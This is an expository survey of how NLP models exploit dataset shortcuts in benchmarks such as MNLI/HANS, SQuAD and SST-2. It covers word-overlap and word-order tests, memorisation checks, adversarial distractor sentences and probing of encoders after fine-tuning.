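Other shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs in the training data that are entailed and only 261 that are not. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

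McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs made from templates, to find out whether models had learned to equate overlap with entailment. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one before it in the table. For each rule, half the pairs are entailed, so the rule gives the right answer, and half are not. The last two columns give the accuracy of BERT-base after fine-tuning on MNLI, where it scored 84%.

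| Rule: a premise entails ... | A pair on which the rule fails | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

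Guessing between two possible answers would score 50%, so accuracies of 4% and 16% point to a consistent error, the one these rules predict. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, although the sentences are harder than those in MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Linguists scored 97%.

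BERT correctly rejected about half of the inferences to clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", but none of those that swap subject and object, such as inferring "The artist mentioned the senators" from "The senators mentioned the artist". The second result is surprising because edge probing and tests of subject-verb agreement suggest that BERT encodes which noun is the subject. McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning destroyed this information. They think MNLI contains too few examples that show how subjects and objects affect inference.

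They tested this by adding 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). BERT could have reached the perfect scores by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also withheld some of them from training. BERT then did well on some of the missing types but scored 0% on withheld passives. When the entailed passives were missing, for example, it labelled them "not entailed", probably because all the passives left in training had that label. On an outside set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

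Even a few hundred counterexamples in the training data affect HANS scores. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counted 727 non-entailed training pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The more of these it removed, the worse pretrained models did on HANS, until most were near chance. Removing equally many random pairs made no difference. The largest model, RoBERTa-large, held up slightly better. Low HANS scores are therefore evidence about a model and its training data together, not about what its architecture can learn. Continuing to train BERT on the examples that *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) selects with simpler models also raises HANS scores, but slightly lowers MNLI accuracy.

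### Shuffled sentences

If a model compares only the words in the two sentences, word order should hardly affect its predictions. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, moving every word from its original place. RoBERTa-large still predicted "entailment" for one pair in which the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and the premise was also shuffled.

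Their headline result is that RoBERTa-large correctly labels at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program choosing among the three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The model's average accuracy on shuffled versions is more useful. It was 70.7% for pairs the model had labelled correctly in their normal order and 38.3% for pairs it had got wrong. A model that ignored order completely would score 100% and 0% respectively. Together these figures put RoBERTa-large's average accuracy at about 67% on shuffled pairs, compared with 90.6% on normal ones, so word order affects some of its answers but most don't depend on it.

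Two NLI experts labelled 200 sentence pairs with shuffled words and scored 58% and 38%. Sinha and colleagues had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa-large got right, so comparing the experts with the model is unfair to the experts. Still, the experts' difficulty suggests that the model was not recovering the sentences' meaning as a person would.

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again, this time also training it to be as uncertain as possible on shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score by giving all shuffled pairs the same label, and accuracy on normal pairs did not suffer. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the model can't tell a sentence from a jumble. Information about word order was available to the model, but ordinary MNLI training did little to make it rely on that information.

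### Machine-written hypotheses and informal text

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the SNLI training premises. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak still agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on human ones, so GPT-4 seems to use many of the same shortcuts as the crowd workers, but more consistently.

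Words that carry no information about the label can also mislead models. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, rewrote test pairs in the style of text messages. Slang spellings such as "gonna" lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Adding a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the hypothesis lowered MNLI accuracy from 81.5% to 75.5% for ELECTRA-small and from 90.6% to 87.6% for RoBERTa-large. On SNLI, the fillers made ELECTRA more likely to predict contradiction. "No cap" contains a negation, which might explain part of the shift, but "deadass" had the same effect on a sentence about boys playing football. Adding informal copies of the training pairs removed the problem. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, lost only 0.7 points on MNLI.

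### Shortcuts or memorised test items?

A large language model that answers correctly when half the words are missing may have memorised the item, since MNLI has been on the web for years. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate this explanation from the use of shortcuts. They tested eight large models and several fine-tuned encoders on damaged versions of MNLI and of ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to find hypotheses that strong models misclassified.

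The "girlfriend" pair above shows what the damage does. Without nouns it reads "Met my first that" and "I didn't meet my first until later", and the negation still suggests a contradiction. With only nouns and verbs, the negation disappears as well. To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (normal score − chance).

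RoBERTa-base falls from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI when the nouns are missing. Chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5/54.5 = 72.

Damaged text also makes many models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49, so about a third of its apparent loss of performance came from a shift towards one label rather than from lost information.

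The table gives R for the eight models, first on the two benchmarks and then on new items.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
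| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Every model keeps more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. The difference is small only for Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on just 400 items per task. Model size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, score almost the same on MNLI.

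If memorisation explained the contrast, more of MNLI than of ANLI should appear in the models' training data. The OLMo developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for runs of 13 words from each item. They found 21% of MNLI premises but over 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. They rarely found long hypotheses from either benchmark. They then tested whether the damage lowered accuracy by a different amount on items whose premises they had found than on the remaining items. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, when about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrases, and training data was unavailable for most of the models.

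To test the shortcut explanation, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, and again split the pairs into easy and hard. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, it lost more on easy pairs, as expected if function words like "not" and "never" had been helping it. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern. The other five models did not fully show it, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed.

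The new items provide the strongest evidence against memorisation. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote some hypotheses following MNLI's instructions and examples, and others avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept the 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-avoiding pairs on which everyone agreed, plus 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-avoiding ones. The MNLI-style items are easier to guess than MNLI itself, which fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models exaggerate the human habits. The lower score on the cue-avoiding items suggests that newer models can largely avoid those habits when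 told to.

No model could have memorised these items, yet all eight kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones when nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free items. Memorised test pairs therefore can't fully explain why models cope with damaged MNLI text, although the hosted models may still have memorised some of MNLI. A model could also have learned the cues themselves from copies of MNLI's training data.

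The evidence that the models use shortcuts is good but less conclusive. In "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", the negation is a cue and also part of what the sentence means. A careful reader would therefore do better with it when the nouns are missing and worse when it is removed, just as a model relying on the cue would. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than those in the other new set, and most items had only one human label. Within the MNLI-style set, however, the models lost 11 to 28 points less from removing the nouns on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others, and the difference was reliable in seven of the eight models.

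The models scored between 93% and 98% on undamaged cue-free items, so they can draw inferences of this kind when no known cue is available, though these items were fairly easy and the human labels on them agreed. MNLI can't show whether a model relies on cues or works out the inference, because both often lead to the same answer.

Models can also use knowledge of the world to answer correctly without the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran similar tests on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions that come with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the wording contained few useful cues. Without the passages, five large models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premises, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.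 The same may be true of ANLI, which takes its premises from Wikipedia. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI.

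## Shortcuts in SQuAD and SST-2

Many of MNLI's cues are in the hypothesis, so a classifier can use them without the premise. The main shortcut in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is to match words in the question with words in the paragraph, which requires both inputs. In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, one word such as "thrilling" is often enough to predict the label.

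### Questions written with the paragraph in view

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asked crowd workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph. The workers highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a span of that paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 questions.

The workers who wrote SQuAD's questions had about four minutes per paragraph and could see the paragraph as they wrote. The instructions told them to avoid its wording, and the web page blocked copying. But it is hard to ask about a sentence without reusing its names and technical terms, and this overlap helps a system find the answer. An early linear classifier by Rajpurkar and colleagues, whose features included the words that question and sentence share, picked a span in the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Its F1 was only 51.0 because it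 often chose the wrong words within that sentence. In a sample of 192 questions, only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

### Predicting and scoring one answer

A fine-tuned BERT returns the span whose start and end scores have the highest sum. Suppose a paragraph contains "movement of the monsoon trough", where "movement" has a start score of 3.1, "monsoon" a start score of 3.4 and "trough" an end score of 5.0. The full phrase gets 8.1 and "monsoon trough" gets 8.4, so the model returns "monsoon trough".

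If the annotator highlighted the longer phrase, this answer gets 0 for exact match, which requires the same words, but F1 gives partial credit. The scoring program ignores punctuation and articles, so the longer phrase counts as four words. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. Each test question has at least three human answers, and the model's answer can match any of them. If another annotator highlighted only "monsoon trough", exact match and F1 are both 1.

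Rajpurkar and colleagues use this pair of phrases to illustrate how people's answers differ. They scored one person's answers against the others' on the first version of the dataset and got 77.0% exact match and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches came from including or omitting inessential words. A model that has seen 87,000 training answers can learn where annotators usually start and end an answer, so it could beat the human score without understanding the paragraphs better than people do.

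### The most similar sentence and the right type of entity

Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, discuss a SQuAD question about the philosopher Leo Strauss: "Where was the author of Thoughts of Machiavelli born?" In shortened form, the paragraph contains these sentences:

| Sentence | Words shared with the question | Location |
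| --- | --- | --- |
| Leo Strauss was a German-American political philosopher | was | – |
| He was born in Germany | was, born | Germany |
| Thoughts on Machiavelli is a book by Leo Strauss | Thoughts, Machiavelli | – |

A careful reader learns from the third sentence that Strauss wrote the book, works out that "he" in the second is Strauss, and answers "Germany". The shortcut is to choose the sentence most like the question and then an entity of the right type. Here two sentences tie, each sharing two words with the question, but "where" requires a location, and only one of the sentences contains one. The full paragraph also mentions the United States, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues rule out because "Germany" goes with the verb "born". Neither version of the shortcut requires knowing who "he" is.

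They automated the shortcut with a word-overlap count and a classifier that predicts the answer type from the question. The automated shortcut solves at least 21% of SQuAD questions. It could apply only to the 52% or so whose answers are names, dates or numbers, and it solves roughly two fifths of those. On Quoref, a dataset designed to require working out what pronouns refer to, it solves only 6.3% of questions.

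### Misleading sentences

The 21% figure describes the questions and doesn't show that trained models answer them this way. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested the models by adding to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the method works as follows.

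1. Replace names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with opposites. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Chicago".
3. Turn the result into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

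For each question, Jia and Liang tried every approved version of the added sentence and kept the one that produced the model's worst answer. The average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this score counts only the worst of several attempts at each question, so some of the drop reflects ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, human F1 fell by 3.4 points and the models' average fell by 29.

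The errors suggest that the models relied on matching words. When the four models studied most closely failed, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. One of them, BiDAF, predicts the start and end of an answer independently, and sometimes only the predicted end was in the added sentence. In 5.0% of its failures, the single-model version returned more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. Models were more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. For the ensemble version of BiDAF, the question and the original paragraph shared a run of four words in 41.5% of successes and 21.0% of failures.

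Training on such sentences helped only against the same attack. BiDAF's F1 on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it was 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence first. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. All 16 models predate BERT, so these figures are weak evidence of how later models would do.

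### Questions or passages alone

SQuAD looks much better on a partial-input test like the ones for MNLI. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested QANet, one of the best SQuAD models of the time. It reached an F1 of 79.1 with matching questions and passages, but only 14.8 when they assigned the questions at random, so that only the passage was informative. To make only the question informative, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to its questions among them, and QANet scored 4.0.

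Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be unusually well designed. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, an artificial reading dataset, a model without the right questions was more than 50% accurate. But their test can find only shortcuts that need just the question or just the passage. It misses the sentence-and-type shortcut, which compares the two.

### Unanswerable questions and their cues

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, traced the weakness to the guarantee that every paragraph contains the answer. With that guarantee, a model only has to find the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it as an answer. Their SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that have no answer in the paragraph.

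Crowd workers wrote these unanswerable questions to be relevant to the paragraph and to have a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. So the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer, but a model could wrongly give the name of the act. A model gets full marks for declining to answer and zero for anything else. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) notes that systems often use the marker token before the text to represent "no answer".

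The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the old test but 66.3 on the new one. On the new test, people scored 89.5 and a program that never answers scored 48.9. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible one the workers had in mind. The new questions were hard for the systems of 2018, but within two years models had passed the human scores on both versions.

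The unanswerable questions added in SQuAD 2.0 also introduced new cues. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never", compared with 33% of all training questions. They also negated the test questions, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept its original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on four other datasets kept theirs 48% to 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model may have changed its answers because it understands negation, or because it learned to treat "n't" as a sign that a question has no answer.

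This cue can explain only a small part of the overall score, because just 9% of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled involved negation. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* cites an analysis by Yatskar, who found that two other cues, false premises and jumbled names, make many of the unanswerable questions relatively easy to spot.

### Transfer to other datasets

A model that has learned to read should also do well on question-answering datasets it wasn't trained on. Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT-base on five datasets and tested each model on all of them. For each dataset listed, the table compares the F1 of the SQuAD 2.0 model with that of a model trained on that dataset.

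| | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Trained on the same dataset | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |

The SQuAD model is 12 to 25 points behind on the other datasets. Shortcuts may not explain all of this gap, since the datasets also differ in other ways, such as answer length, which averages 14 words in QuAC and 3 in SQuAD. More of the five models answered a question correctly when more of its words occurred in the passage, which is stronger evidence of word matching. When a question was unanswerable, high overlap led more models to wrongly give an answer.

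Some of their other results are weaker evidence. The SQuAD model still scored 49.5 F1, 65% of its normal score, when the question was removed. But half of the questions in this test set are unanswerable, so a model that never answers would score about 50. When Sen and Saffari gave 90% of the answerable training questions random answers, F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 32.1. They took the remaining score as a sign that some questions are trivial. But about 8,700 training questions still had correct answers, which may be enough for a pretrained model to learn something about the task.

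### Measuring reliance on named shortcuts

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) measured how much models rely on seven features of SQuAD questions. For each feature, they split the validation questions into two groups, such as those where a word from the question is close to the answer and those where none is. They repeatedly sampled each group, calculated the model's exact-match scores, and used the gap between the two groups' ranges of scores as the measure of reliance. If the better group scores between 82% and 86% and the worse group between 70% and 74%, the measured reliance is 82 − 74 = 8 points.

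| | Distance from question words to answer | Number of entities of the right type | Answer length | Average of all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 8.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4.8 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| T0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 0.3 | 0.7 | 13.6 | 2.2 |

People lose as much on long answers as the models do, so the long-answer column probably reflects how hard it is for anyone to decide where a long answer ends. The distance column is better evidence of a shortcut, because BERT-base does much worse when the question's words are far from the answer, while people are almost unaffected. Larger or more broadly trained models come closer to people. T0 and Flan-T5 were both trained on many tasks given as instructions, but only Flan-T5's training included SQuAD, so its near-human result may not carry over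 to unfamiliar questions.

These measurements also make transfer to other datasets a weaker test of reading. Mikula and colleagues retrained BERT-base with a method meant to reduce its reliance on word distance. Its average F1 on three other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but its reliance on distance also rose, from 8.6 to 9.7. Shortcuts that work on SQuAD can also work on other datasets, so a model can score higher on those datasets while relying more on the shortcuts.

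All of these models are several years old. SQuAD scores are harder to interpret for current models, because the paragraphs come from Wikipedia and a large model may already have learned the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's BioASQ results suggest the same for biomedical questions.

### Film reviews and word polarity

SST-2 comes from a project meant to test how the parts of a sentence combine. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues divided 11,855 sentences into the phrases of their parse trees and collected sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases. A model could learn separately from "dull", "not dull" and the whole sentence. The original labels run from very negative to very positive, but SST-2 leaves out neutral items and merges the rest into positive and negative. This probably makes individual words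 better predictors of the label, since a sentence with no clearly positive or negative word is more likely to be neutral. SST-2 became one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a collection of English benchmarks that also includes MNLI.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much words reveal without their order. They fine-tuned base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on GLUE tasks, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each test item. They used only items that a model had labelled correctly before shuffling, with both labels equally common, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. Shuffling lowered accuracy on SST-2 to 84.0%. RoBERTa gave "the film's performances are thrilling" the same label with full confidence after the words were shuffled.

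The 84% accuracy slightly overstates how often words alone determine the label, because a model that guesses is right half of the time. If words alone determined the label for 68% of the sentences and the models guessed on the other 32%, accuracy would also be 84%. Consistent with this estimate, about 65% of the development sentences were ones that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions that Pham and colleagues tried.

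They then looked for the word that contributed most to RoBERTa's prediction in each of these sentences. When a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of the development set. Their data don't fully support this, because the dictionary contained only about 57% of the top words, which limited the check to roughly 37% of the set. They also chose each word because it supported the label that RoBERTa had correctly predicted. In a review containing both "thrilling" and "dull", this procedure would tend to pick whichever word agreed with the label, but a program without the trained model would have no basis for choosing between them.

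### Negation and contrast

A classifier that ignores word order can't label every sentence correctly. "It's not dull, it's brilliant" and "It's not brilliant, it's dull" contain the same words but have opposite labels, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. The same applies to "The cast is brilliant but the film is dull" and "The cast is dull but the film is brilliant", where the clause after "but" usually decides the label.

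Socher and colleagues built a network that combines the vectors of short phrases into vectors for longer ones. According to a review of their work, *Socher et al. Recursive Deep Models …*, it raised accuracy on whole sentences from 80% to 85.4% and captured negation accurately. Fine-tuned models score higher. RoBERTa reaches 94.5% on ordinary SST-2 sentences but loses about 16% of its correct answers when the words are shuffled, so it doesn't rely on word polarity alone. The drop doesn't show how well it handles negation or contrast, because shuffling disrupts other constructions too.

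A test of negation needs sentences in which removing the negation would change the correct answer. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) calls such negations important. The "not" in "The film is not dull" is important, but the "never" in "This dull film never surprises" isn't, because the review stays negative without it. The paper also finds that negation is rarer in language-understanding datasets than in general English text. A model can therefore do badly on important negations and lose few points overall, which is one reason researchers write small sets of contrasting examples.

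### Overlap and polarity compared

QNLI, another GLUE task, is built from SQuAD and allows a direct comparison with SST-2. The task is to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Shuffling the question left accuracy at 89.4%, higher than the 84.0% on SST-2. When Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns to make "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still predicted with 99% confidence that a passage about Phillips managing Apollo contained the answer.

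RoBERTa-base has 144 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. On QNLI, 15 of them linked similar words in the question and the passage. Switching off those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is good evidence that RoBERTa uses word overlap. It doesn't show that the model relies on overlap alone, since a careful reader also has to match words to find the relevant part of a passage.

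Word overlap in SQuAD and word polarity in SST-2 are both useful clues that fail in particular cases. A word shared with the question shows where an answer may be but not what it is, so an added sentence that repeats the question's words can mislead a model without changing the facts in the original paragraph. In SST-2, a word like "thrilling" is part of the opinion that the label describes, and it misleads only when something else in the sentence reverses or outweighs it. Relying on it is therefore closer to incomplete reading than to exploiting an annotation artefact.

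Insensitivity to word order is largely a property of the tasks. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling the words reduced accuracy to 50.7%, the level of guessing. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a variety of tasks outside GLUE also require word order. Pham and colleagues found that training a model to notice word order does little to improve its scores on SQuAD 2.0 and SST-2. They first trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words and then fine-tuned it on each task as usual. The extra training made the model more sensitive to order on SST-2, where it kept 77.0% of its correct answers after shuffling, compared with 84.3% without that training. But its average accuracy on normal SST-2 sentences fell slightly, from 94.5% to 94.2%, and its average F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose by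 only 0.13 points.

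## What fine-tuning on a benchmark does to encoded grammar

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI usually accepts, wrongly, that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Yet edge probes on pretrained BERT recover semantic roles with an F1 above 90. Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies of syntax, and 85% reported recovering the information they looked for. Either fine-tuning erases the grammar, or the fine-tuned model retains it but doesn't use it. Researchers have probed encoders again after fine-tuning to try to find out which.

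Newer models show the same mismatch. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving although "Mary" is nearer to the verb. When asked who leaves, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right noun for 25% of these sentences, worse than guessing, while a linear probe reached 90%. The test had only 24 sentences of this kind, in three languages, and the 90% is inflated because it is the best result over many layers and combinations of vectors. Instruction tuning also lowered the best probe score over all 48 sentences, from 94% to 83% in this model and from 81% to 63% in Llama 3.2 1B. So further training can make grammar harder to recover, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few sentences.

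### Edge probing before and after

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, then froze each encoder and trained new edge probes on it. The table gives the probes' F1 on pretrained BERT and the change from that score, in points, for each fine-tuned encoder, for BERT's starting vectors (the lexical baseline) and for a BERT with random weights.

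| Task | Pretrained | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Starting vectors | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
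| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relation classification | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't forget its grammar during fine-tuning, though its final predictions may not use it. The MNLI results support this. The semantic role score drops by 0.36 points, compared with 15.04 for the random encoder, and the model that fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" was fine-tuned on MNLI.

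The losses after fine-tuning on SQuAD are harder to dismiss as noise. Repeated fine-tuning runs differ by about 0.7 points, and the scores for semantic roles and dependencies fall by three to four times that much. Context adds 13.57 points to the semantic role score, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed about a fifth of that gain.

Structural probes, which recover parse trees from distances between vectors, gave a similar result. They did slightly worse after fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, mainly in the final layer. After fine-tuning on parsing, they did better from layer 5 upwards, which makes sense because parsing and the probe use the same information.

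Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model's vectors are grouped while barely changing a probe's accuracy. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided vectors into clusters so that each cluster contained only one label and no two clusters overlapped. When they fine-tuned a two-layer BERT to classify prepositions by their function, the number of clusters fell from 402 to 40, one for each label. The accuracy of a probe with hidden layers on the same task rose only from 74.1% to 74.4%.

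### Where the changes are

Merchant and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes representations using representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require choosing a property to probe for. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of 5,000 token vectors, in the pretrained encoder and in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning preserved the tokens' relative similarities.

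On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. With SQuAD, the encoder stayed close to the original up to layer 7, while with parsing it began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, likewise found that fine-tuning hardly affected BERT's lower layers, and that the top layers changed more for word-level tasks like part-of-speech tagging than for sentence-level ones.

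The size of a change in a model's representations doesn't show how much it matters to the task. Merchant and colleagues tested this by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy hardly fell unless they also froze the last two layers, so a model can learn most of what it needs for MNLI by adjusting only the top of the network. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, further trained Llama-3-8B on text in which they had replaced words with related ones. The versions that gained most on other tasks were not necessarily those whose representations had changed most.

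Fine-tuning also changed the vectors much more for text similar to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed an encoder's vectors for Wikipedia sentences very little, but changed those for MNLI pairs considerably. Edge probing data come from other corpora, so the small losses in the table may understate the losses on MNLI pairs.

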